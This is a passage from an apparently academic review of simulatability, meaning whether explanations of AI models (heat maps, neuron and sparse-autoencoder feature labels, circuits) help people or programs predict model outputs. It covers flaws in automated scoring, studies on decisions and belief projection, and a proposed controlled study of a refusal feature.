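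Researchers now use such scores to compare whole models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (October 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active at a time, which removes the need for an autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then judged which of 20 new excerpts would activate each one. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 66.7 percent for one with equally wide layers. A difference this large on the same test is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe.

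Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested autoencoder features, replacing the two-photograph task with one that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants studied strongly activating photographs, heat maps and a synthetic image for a feature, then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and ranged from 71 to about 80 for four more general models of similar size. The 377 participants were most confident describing features from DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate.

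### How far to trust an automatic score

Programs that predict a unit's responses have the same general faults as programs that predict a model's outputs, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found several more faults specific to units.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features received fuzzing scores similar to those from trained models. As a control, the researchers gave every token in the trained model a new random code each time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. A random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so some of its features respond to one particular word and are easy to explain and predict. The scores may be correct for these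 features, but a high average doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

A feature's score also depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording an explanation made little difference to its correlation score. Drawing new excerpts from the same collection of text changed the scores so much that the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. For every kind of score, choices about the scoring procedure mattered more than the design of the autoencoder. Averages over many features were fairly stable, so the problem is worst for a researcher who picks out a few features for their high scores.

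Test items can give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their explanations. The excerpts were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91 percent of the positive examples. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the explanations.

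Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks on the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0 percent, and its advantage would no longer be significant. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 96.9 percent.

The original test by Bills and colleagues shows something similar. In a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first, and predicting activity throughout those five gives 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used it. Still, a simulator can get a fair score by recognising which excerpts contain activity, without knowing which words cause it.

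Chen found little sign that the scorers on Neuronpedia had used the position of the marks, and no proof that the flaw changes which features rank highest. On new excerpts cut at random points, predictions from a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with actual activation when it was given the right explanations, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The shuffled explanations are a control, and the large difference is the clearest evidence that these explanations help a program predict features. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in activation.

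### From a unit to the model

Someone who could predict a unit's activations perfectly might still be unable to predict the model's output. The unit's explanation describes which inputs activate it, but the output depends on what later layers do with that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the next word to begin with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Its explanation and score would be the same in either case.

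Bills and colleagues had a second score that takes the output into account. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed, compared with the change from replacing them with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with simulated ones makes no difference to the model's output, and 0 if the simulation does no better than using the neuron's average activation. The study found that ordinary correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used it, because the ablation score took a lot of computation. Even the ablation score measures only whether the simulated activations are close enough to the real ones to preserve the model's output. A reader of the explanation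 still doesn't learn how the neuron affects that output.

Huang and colleagues tested this more directly. Suppose a model completes "The year after 1985 is" with "1986", and one of its neurons supposedly represents years. If the researchers give that neuron the value it has when the sentence contains "2003", the model should answer "2004". In tests of this kind, they found that changing the neuron had little or no effect, even when its explanation had a high score. The model may represent a concept such as the year across many neurons, in which case changing one would do little even if it contributes. The explanation of that one neuron would then also be of little use for predicting the answer.

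Some features are easier to explain by their effects on a model's output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. An explanation of a feature's effects is closer to what someone predicting the output needs. However, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that the effects of changing a feature in Llama 3.1 depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They conclude that research should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what a model writes.

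Predicting a model's output usually requires many units. In their model of children's stories, Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 neurons were enough to reproduce most of the model's confidence that "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" continues with "eat". For 14 of 15 other sentences, 50 neurons or fewer were enough. The researchers designed this five-layer model to be easy to interpret, and they found the neurons by starting from an output they already knew. These results don't show whether a person could read descriptions of such neurons and predict the next word in a new sentence.

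The image studies in CRAFT and VisionLogic came closest to an answer, because they showed people what a network's internal features respond to and then had them predict the network's output. These explanations helped people predict the output for images of huskies and wolves in some of the tests, but not for images of foxes.

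## Does better prediction show that an explanation is useful?

When an explanation doesn't help people predict a network's output, as happened with the foxes, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation is useless. Hong and Roth, for example, measure simulatability in order to capture how useful explanations are. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An explanation is useful because it gives people a better understanding of the model.
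2. People who understand a model better predict its outputs better.
3. The participants, training and test items in an experiment represent the cases that matter in practice.
4. Therefore, an explanation that doesn't improve prediction in the experiment isn't useful.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The reverse, that an explanation is useful if it improves prediction, does not follow from them, because people might predict a model better without understanding it, or understand it better without making better decisions.

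### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75 percent of the meals. Its explanation was either a list of recognised ingredients or four photographs of similar meals.

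In the prediction task, 183 online workers saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the system's answer. In the decision task, 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no help.

| Task and measure | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
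| Prediction: correct when the explanation was wrong | 41% | 40% |
| Prediction: share of people who preferred it | 38% | 62% |
| Decision: correct when the system was right | 81% | 78% |
| Decision: correct when the system was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Decision: share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |

People predicted the system equally well whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, so the prediction task gave no reason to choose between them. In the decision task, people were much better at rejecting wrong answers when they saw similar meals, yet most of them preferred the ingredient lists. With similar meals, they could notice, for example, that the system had matched a plate of churros with sweet potato fries.

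Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the explanations in the prediction task, because they have to study them to predict the system's answer but can judge a meal without them. Workers found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals, so in the decision task they may have skipped the lists and accepted the system's answer. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, eight preferred the similar meals, as workers had in the prediction task. Most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may have differed from the online workers in other ways.

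The study shows that a prediction task can miss a difference that affects decisions. Everyone in the prediction task saw explanations, so the study doesn't show that an explanation improved decisions without improving prediction. Participants also saw the explanation of the meal they were asked about, which the better-controlled studies avoid. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68 to 74 percent, but people would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the system's answer.

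Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found better prediction without better use. People who saw the two-feature formula relied on the apartment model no more than others did, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments. The third experiment measured this reliance as

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where m is the model's price, u₁ a person's estimate before seeing it and u₂ the estimate afterwards. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a price of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight hardly differed between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who knew only that the model used eight features.

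Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should first specify a decision and then value an explanation by how much it improves that decision. In one of their examples, a doctor scores 1 for ordering a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for ordering one on a healthy patient, and 0.5 for ordering none. Using hospital data, they estimated that a doctor who made ideal use of each patient's information would score about 0.12 higher on average than one who ignored it. An explanation can't raise the score by more than that unless the doctor knows something that isn't in the data. If the possible improvement were close to zero, researchers couldn't judge an explanation's quality from its failure to improve decisions.

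### Prediction without understanding, and understanding without prediction

Someone who has learned from feedback that a model nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?" can predict that answer without knowing why the model gives it.

People can also predict well from a wrong theory, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants did. For example, if a network answers "wolf" whenever the background is white, a participant who thinks it responds to cold weather will predict correctly for every animal in the snow. Only an unusual picture, such as a husky on white sand, would reveal the mistake. Counterfactual simulation can include such cases, but only if the researcher thinks of them.

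These examples show that good predictions don't prove understanding. An explanation that doesn't improve predictions may still be useful, because people may understand a model and still be unable to predict its outputs. Someone who has the eight-feature apartment formula knows exactly how the model works and could predict every price with a calculator, but a test without one largely measures mental arithmetic.

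Similarly, the word list in Arora and colleagues' experiment helped participants edit reviews but did not detectably improve their predictions.

Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that are evidence of understanding, none of which captures understanding completely. On this view, failing a prediction test is evidence against understanding, but success at another task, such as editing, can outweigh that failure.

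### Participants, training and test items

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers who spent little time with the model. Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task took seven minutes on average. A loan officer or radiologist might use the same system for years and would know far more about the subject.

This difference doesn't always explain a null result. Arora and colleagues' participants spent 90 minutes with a model, and explanations still did not help them predict what it would do. Lay participants are also sometimes the right people to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose them because many people who use or are affected by such models are not experts.

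Simple tasks can make explanations look better or worse than they are. The husky network had one obvious flaw, which a heat map could easily reveal, but a model in real use may have many small ones. Results may not carry over even to another task in the same field. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which experts' and end users' rankings of the desirable properties of explanations varied with the task, regardless of the application.

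### No effect and no effect detected

Even if the premises were true, the argument would need evidence that explanations improved prediction little or not at all, which a small study can't provide. The 2023 experiment on reviews of chocolate bars was large enough to provide it, but concluding from such evidence that the explanations were useless still depends on the premises.

An average can also hide gains for some people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's score by the same amount. If an explanation raises a quarter of participants' scores by 20 points and doesn't change the rest, the average gain is five points, too small for most of these studies to detect.

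Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions. This is evidence against a large, general benefit, but gains on some tasks may have cancelled out losses on others.

### What people already know about the task

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why results vary so much. It distinguishes three things a person may try to judge: the right answer, the model's output, and whether the model is wrong. An explanation can help with one of these without helping with the others.

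Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball" whenever the model outputs "sports", the alien can learn to predict that output. But the alien doesn't know what either word means, so it can't tell whether "sports" is the right topic. It could therefore get much better at predicting the model's outputs without getting any better at catching its mistakes.

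Chen, Feng and colleagues prove two general results:

- When people can't see the model's output, an explanation calculated from the model can help them predict it, even if they know nothing about the task.
- When people can see the output, an explanation calculated from the model alone can't help them find the right answer or recognise an error, unless they bring knowledge of the task.

The second result holds because the explanation E depends only on the input X and the model g. Once these are fixed, E is independent of the right answer Y:

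E ⫫ Y | X, g

The proof assumes that the output is already the model's best guess, so the explanation contains no further clue about whether the output is wrong. Real explanations may contain such clues, as the Grad-CAM maps did in the 2018 study of questions about pictures. However, the program that used those maps had learned from labelled failures, so it had the kind of knowledge that the alien lacks.

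In a related result, Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the output, and knows how both relate to the truth, gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Explanations help people because people can't extract all the information that the input and output already contain.

People who know something about the task can use an explanation to judge whether the model relies on relevant information and uses it sensibly. But their knowledge can also mislead them. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. A reader who thinks the word is irrelevant might reject a correct output.

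People who know the right answer can recognise an error from the output alone, without an explanation. Explanations can therefore improve decisions most when people know something about the task but not the answer.

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of prior beliefs by asking 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, given that person's age and education. Participants also saw an invented AI prediction, with one of the two attributes highlighted as its reason. People accepted 71 percent of the predictions when the attributes were labeled "feature A" and "feature B", but 54 percent when they knew what the attributes were. The size of this gap depends on the chosen cases, since half of the predictions contradicted common beliefs about income.

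A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, using the 70 people who believed that income rises with both education and age and that education matters more. They accepted 91 percent of a set of predictions when the explanation highlighted education, and 84 percent of the same predictions when it highlighted age. The experiment shows that prior beliefs affect how people use explanations, but it does not directly test the two theorems because it measured acceptance, not correct decisions.

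### Projecting one's own judgement onto the model

People also have expectations about the model itself. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs, each with two possible labels, and asked which label a network had chosen. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs.

| Group | Network right | Network wrong | Overall |
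|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Example photographs and heat maps | 79% | 44% | 55% |

Without explanations, people usually expected the network to give the label they would have given. Explanations helped them anticipate its errors, but also led them to expect errors where there were none. If a is the share of photographs that the network gets right, the net gain in percentage points is about

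gain = 11.4(1 − a) − 6.4a

The explanations raise people's accuracy only when the network is right less than about 64 percent of the time. If people behaved the same way with a network that was right 80 percent of the time, the explanations would lower their accuracy by about 3 points.

These people may have projected their own judgement onto the network, or assumed that it was accurate. These possibilities are hard to separate when a task is easy. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used choices that mostly have no right answer, such as how much money to bet or give away. In January 2025, 300 people made nine such choices and then predicted, with a bonus for accuracy, what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf.

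On every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. Individuals' predictions also tended to match their own choices, which is hard to explain by a belief that the model is accurate. People with more experience of AI showed no sign of predicting better. In a follow-up experiment, people projected their choices onto other people about as strongly as they had onto GPT-4o. He and colleagues think that newer models may come closer to what people expect on average, but that individuals will probably still project their own preferences.

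Projection also affects how people read explanations. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare a heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves:

P(label given the map) ∝ P(label before the map) × fit between the map and the label

Suppose someone sees a photograph of a barn and thinks there is an 80 percent chance the network answered "barn" and a 20 percent chance it answered "flagpole". The map highlights a weathervane on the roof. If the person thinks this highlighting fits "flagpole" four times as well as "barn", they should now consider the two answers equally likely, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

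On 89 photographs, the theory's estimates of how accurately people would predict the network correlated at 0.86 with their actual accuracy. People's expectations without a map accounted for much of this correlation, but including the maps significantly improved the estimates. The maps raised accuracy by 8 points on average and lowered it on 33 photographs. The theory implies that even a faithful map will mislead people if it resembles the map they would have drawn for the wrong label.

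### How much of the argument survives

Defenders of prediction tests can reply that prediction is closer to understanding than the critics think. Yang, Folke and Shafto define understanding as agreement between what a model does and what a person expects it to do. Anyone who rejects this definition should name something else that understanding lets people do, so that researchers can test for it.

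Predictions can also be scored objectively, whereas ratings are subjective. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, and Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings tracked accuracy only among people whose explanations were fully correct, and real users usually can't check whether theirs are. Buçinca and colleagues' results give more reason to distrust ratings than prediction tests, because people's preferences reversed when the task changed.

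Directly testing whether explanations improve people's decisions is expensive, and the results can be hard to interpret. Baer and colleagues note that when a wrong explanation leads to worse decisions, people may have misunderstood the model or changed how much they trusted it. A prediction test checks for misunderstanding separately from trust.

The relevance of such a test depends on what the user needs to judge. The first two columns of the table are based on Chen, Feng and colleagues' discussion of different users.

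| User | What the user needs to judge | Relevance of a prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checking that a model obeys the law | The model's outputs and errors | High |
| Developer looking for errors | Where the outputs are wrong | High, if the developer knows the right answers |
| Loan applicant planning an appeal | How the model decides, and whether it was wrong | Moderate, and higher if the test uses changed inputs |
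| Doctor who already sees the output | The right answer | Low |

If a precise experiment with realistic participants and test items finds no gain in prediction accuracy, the explanation probably doesn't help such people anticipate the model's outputs under those conditions. That would be a serious problem for an auditor, but the explanation might still help someone edit an input or reject a wrong answer. A gain in a well-controlled experiment shows that participants obtained usable information about the model, but researchers would have to test the participants' decisions to find out whether they use it well.

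## What the designs offer as standards for mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already treat prediction as part of understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Yet few researchers test an explanation by comparing how well people or programs predict a model's behaviour with and without it.

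Interpretability researchers usually check claims about a network's parts with methods other than forward simulation. In ablation, they switch off a part and see whether the behaviour disappears. In patching, they replace a part's activation with its value from another input. For example, they might move activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. In reconstruction, they replace the original activations with a simpler substitute, such as an autoencoder's approximation, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the most common way to score an explanation of a single unit is probably to ask people whether it fits the inputs that activate the unit most.

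Unlike these checks, a prediction test with a control group shows whether someone who has the explanation can predict what the model will do with a new prompt, and whether a few examples of its outputs would have helped just as much.

### Calls for testable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too rarely ran controlled experiments with people. They showed how to improve the vague claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody can refute this claim, because it's unclear what "foundation" rules out. A better version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes the alternative hypothesis that the network represents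 curves across many neurons, in which case removing the shared pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis and ask whether it predicts the network's behaviour well. They say researchers in the field have often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish whether a part matters from what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so its effect doesn't reveal what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part supposedly performs, then working out which later quantities should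 change and which should stay the same.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention maps, and judged that none currently meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

Only part of this is a call for forward simulation. Leavitt and Morcos come closest, because they recommend Chandrasekaran's and Alqaraawi's early studies of heat maps as examples of how to test explanations on people.

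### Prediction tests from 2025 and 2026

Few studies seem to have tested features or circuits in this way. (A circuit is a group of parts that work together across a network's layers to produce a behaviour.) The closest match to the human designs uses programs as simulators. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each version followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some versions also learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and some to give no reason.

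One language model studied ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then wrote down a rule. A second model applied the rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often the second model's predictions were correct.

| Information added to the ten examples | Models giving no reasons | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
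| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP (a refined gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The 90 percent margins of error are about 2 points. Gradient methods helped moderately, but autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. When a model gave true reasons, reading them helped at least as much as any tool for looking inside it.

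RelP was better at identifying the relevant facts than at improving predictions. It raised the score for naming the right facts, which combines precision and recall, from 62 to 78 among models that gave no reasons, but prediction accuracy rose by only 5 points. To predict a decision, the simulator also needed to know the thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough.

The poor results for autoencoders are discouraging because the planted rules were so simple. But the autoencoders were trained before the rules were planted, so they may have had no features for those rules. The experiment also used a small model, and the simulators may have made poor use of some tools' output.

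In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. Thirty-two volunteers then compared pairs of excerpts from its games and judged which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis such as "the model increasingly plays the part of an emperor". Many of the hypotheses were based on autoencoder features that became more or less active in the transcripts over training, though the autoencoder had been built for a different model. The researchers believe this is the first human study of whether such features help with a practical task.

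The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 28. The study collected 277 responses, about 15 for each of 18 hypotheses, so the individual figures are very uncertain. The researchers also chose excerpts in which the relevant feature was active, so a hypothesis could help people find the chosen excerpt even if the behaviour hadn't become more common. But in a separate test with language models as judges, the average benefit of features was almost the same when the researchers drew both excerpts at random.

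Yan and colleagues also found that helpfulness ratings did not match usefulness. Three experts gave the highest helpfulness ratings to hypotheses that a language model had written by summarising the games. But only 3 of those 14 hypotheses significantly helped the language-model judges, compared with 26 of 29 based on groups of related features and 9 of 20 based on single features.

Two other projects use a model's internal activity to predict its behaviour, without testing whether a reader can use an explanation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers found where the model stored intermediate results on ordinary prompts, then checked whether it still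 computed them when the prompt changed, for example from dollars to lira. Across five tasks, their best method scored about 14 percent higher than earlier methods on a standard measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. The method used the model's activations on the same prompt it was making a prediction about, so the result supports using these activations as a warning signal for wrong answers.

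*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes prediction the goal of training. One program compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and another uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. A good score would show that the list is informative, but people might still be unable to predict anything from it.

### Carrying over the controls

#### An examples-only baseline

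Like a heat map, an explanation of a model's internal parts has to add something to plain examples of its outputs. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's own stated reasons, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's output on it. For a predictor that makes ideal use of everything it has,

gain from W ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

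where I is the information W provides about Y beyond all the rest. A gain of 10 points needs at least 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, per prediction. If W provides no such information, the gain is zero. People aren't ideal predictors, so a tool may still help them by making obvious what the examples already contain. But a good description written without access to the model's activations might do the same, which is a reason to give one to a further comparison group.

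#### Held-out prompts

Test prompts should be new, and some should differ in kind from those researchers used to find and label the unit. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose a masculine word in Spanish. If every doctor in the researchers' data is a man, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" fit the data equally well. Only a different kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor, would tell the two labels apart. Lee and colleagues describe a real case in which a feature linked to refusals in chat conversations failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

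Participants shouldn't see the unit's activation on the test prompt. If they do, the test measures how well the unit works as a detector rather than what participants learned from its explanation.

#### Unexpected behaviour

Circuit studies often examine something the model does correctly. Hu and colleagues mention a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Almost anyone can guess that "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a drink to" will continue with "Tom", so an explanation of the circuit cannot improve their predictions. A balanced test set would also need sentences on which the model fails. Sharkey and colleagues similarly list predicting unusual failures as one way to validate an explanation.

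#### Shuffled labels

Leavitt and Morcos describe a study that compared heat maps from a trained image network with maps from the same network after its parameters were randomized. Many methods produced nearly identical maps for both. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using any information about the network.

For features, the equivalent control is to give participants the label of another feature that is active about as often. Shuffling labels among unrelated features tests whether the right label helps more than a random one, while shuffling them among features with similar themes, which Ronge and colleagues found hard to tell apart, tests whether a label is specific enough to distinguish its feature from similar ones. A wrong label may mislead people, so the study also needs a group that sees examples without a label.

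#### Ordinary activations

People's predictions about image units became much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test pictures with more ordinary ones. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which people gave the same direction in a language model's activations very different meanings, depending on which collection of texts the strongest examples came from. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore had people help estimate how well an explanation fits a unit's activations across all inputs.

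Sampling prompts purely at random is inefficient when a feature is rarely active. If the feature is active on 2 percent of prompts, and its explanation raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on those prompts and not at all on others, the overall gain is 0.4 points. Researchers can include more of the rare prompts, then weight the results by how common each level of activation is. They should publish both the gain on the rare prompts and the weighted overall gain, because a 20-point gain on rare prompts may matter a lot if those prompts are dangerous.

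#### Randomly chosen units

A striking example doesn't show that a method usually works. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers who inspect pictures can choose flattering cases without meaning to. The best of many candidates can also look good by chance. If researchers test 100 useless explanations, each with a margin of error of 10 points, the best will appear to add about 13 points. Researchers should therefore retest a hand-picked unit on new prompts and new participants, and test a random sample of units before making claims about the method as a whole.

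### A study of a refusal feature

Suppose researchers find a feature in a chat model, label it "getting past a lock, password or other barrier", and claim that the feature, when active, makes the model refuse the request. The following study would test that claim.

#### Prompts

The researchers collect requests about locks, passwords and related subjects, choosing them by topic and not by the feature's activation. They run each prompt ten times and keep those on which the model nearly always does the same thing. People who haven't seen the model's outputs then judge whether each request looks improper. The final set has 400 prompts:

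| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request looks improper | 100 | 100 |
| Request looks harmless | 100 | 100 |

A harmless request that the model refuses might be "How do I get into my own shed? I've lost the key." Someone who predicts a refusal whenever a request looks improper will score 50 percent. Half of the prompts in each cell are ordinary chat messages, and half are requests inside longer documents, to test whether the explanation applies in both settings.

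#### Groups and measure

Every participant studies the same 20 examples, which are not among the 400 prompts, with the model's outputs. Each belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Additional material |
|---|---|
| Examples only | None |
| Outside description | A rule that a language model wrote from several hundred of the chat model's outputs, without seeing its activations |
| Shuffled label | The label of a randomly chosen feature, different for each participant, and that feature's activations on the 20 examples |
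| Real explanation | The label of the claimed feature and its activations on the 20 examples |

The researchers tell both feature groups that the model tends to refuse when the feature is active. Participants then predict "refuse" or "answer" for 40 of the 400 prompts, ten from each cell, without seeing any activations. The main measure is how much better the group given the real explanation predicts than each of the other three groups.

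#### Sample size

Even a true explanation may give only a modest gain. Suppose the feature is active on 70 percent of the refused prompts and 20 percent of the answered ones. A person who always knew when it was active, and predicted a refusal exactly then, would be right on 70 percent of the first kind and 80 percent of the second, or 75 percent overall. If people correctly judge whether the feature is active only 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's output, they will score

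0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

The outside description is likely to be the hardest comparison to beat. If that group scores 60 percent, the study needs about 110 people per group, or 440 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person. Since the real explanation must beat all three comparison groups, the researchers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

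#### Switching the feature off

Better predictions wouldn't show that the feature causes the refusals, because the label might describe a subject that the model refuses to discuss for other reasons. The researchers therefore also switch off the feature and count how many of the 200 refusals turn into answers, then do the same with 100 random features of similar activity. Following Leavitt and Morcos, they predict in advance that the effect will be larger on prompts where the feature was more active. They also check that the model's answers on unrelated subjects stay the same.

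| Effect of switching the feature off | Result of the prediction test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer refusals than with random features switched off | The real explanation beats all three groups | The evidence supports the claim |
| Far fewer refusals | It beats the examples and the shuffled labels, but not the outside description | The feature contributes to refusals, but people could learn as much without it |
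| Far fewer refusals | It adds nothing to the examples | The feature contributes to refusals, but its label doesn't help people predict them |
| No more than random features | It beats all three groups | The label describes what the model refuses, but the feature probably isn't the cause |
| No more than random features | It adds nothing to the examples | The claim fails |

With 110 people per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so an estimated gain near zero would rule out a true gain of 5 points. The researchers should also publish accuracy for each of the four cells. If the explanation raises accuracy only on improper requests that the model refuses, it may just be making people expect more refusals.

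This study would test one feature. To support a claim about the method that found it, the researchers would have to repeat the test on features drawn at random from those the method links to refusals. They could use programs for most of these tests and people for a sample of them.

### Objections

A circuit explains a single narrow behaviour, so it may be unfair to expect it to help people predict a model in general. A fair test would include only prompts within the scope that the researchers have claimed, as the refusal study does. They must state that scope before they see the results, or they could exclude every failure afterwards. They could also ask participants whether the explanation applies to each prompt, since people can't use an explanation properly without knowing its limits. Sharkey and colleagues worry that studying selected subtasks encourages methods that won't work in realistic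 settings.

Mechanistic explanations are also often meant for experts or programs, and results from online workers may not generalize well to either, so studies of those explanations should use the intended audience as participants. Zhong and colleagues used language models as simulators because they wanted to know whether the tools provide any usable information. Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, but a study can test the same experts before and after they see the explanation, if it accounts for practice effects. Expertise may also matter less than researchers expect. In Borowski and colleagues' small experiment, people who knew convolutional networks predicted units' responses no better than people who didn't. If a tool is meant to raise an alarm automatically, researchers should compare it with an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals.

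A more serious difficulty is that a true account of a large model may be too long for anyone to follow. Sharkey and colleagues say it is uncertain how far researchers could reduce a real network's calculations to readable code, or how long that code would be. As with the eight-feature apartment formula, people might fail to predict the model even if the account is correct. Researchers could test the account's accuracy by having a program carry it out and comparing the program's predictions with the model's outputs. If they also claim that a shorter summary helps people understand the model, they would have to test the summary on people.

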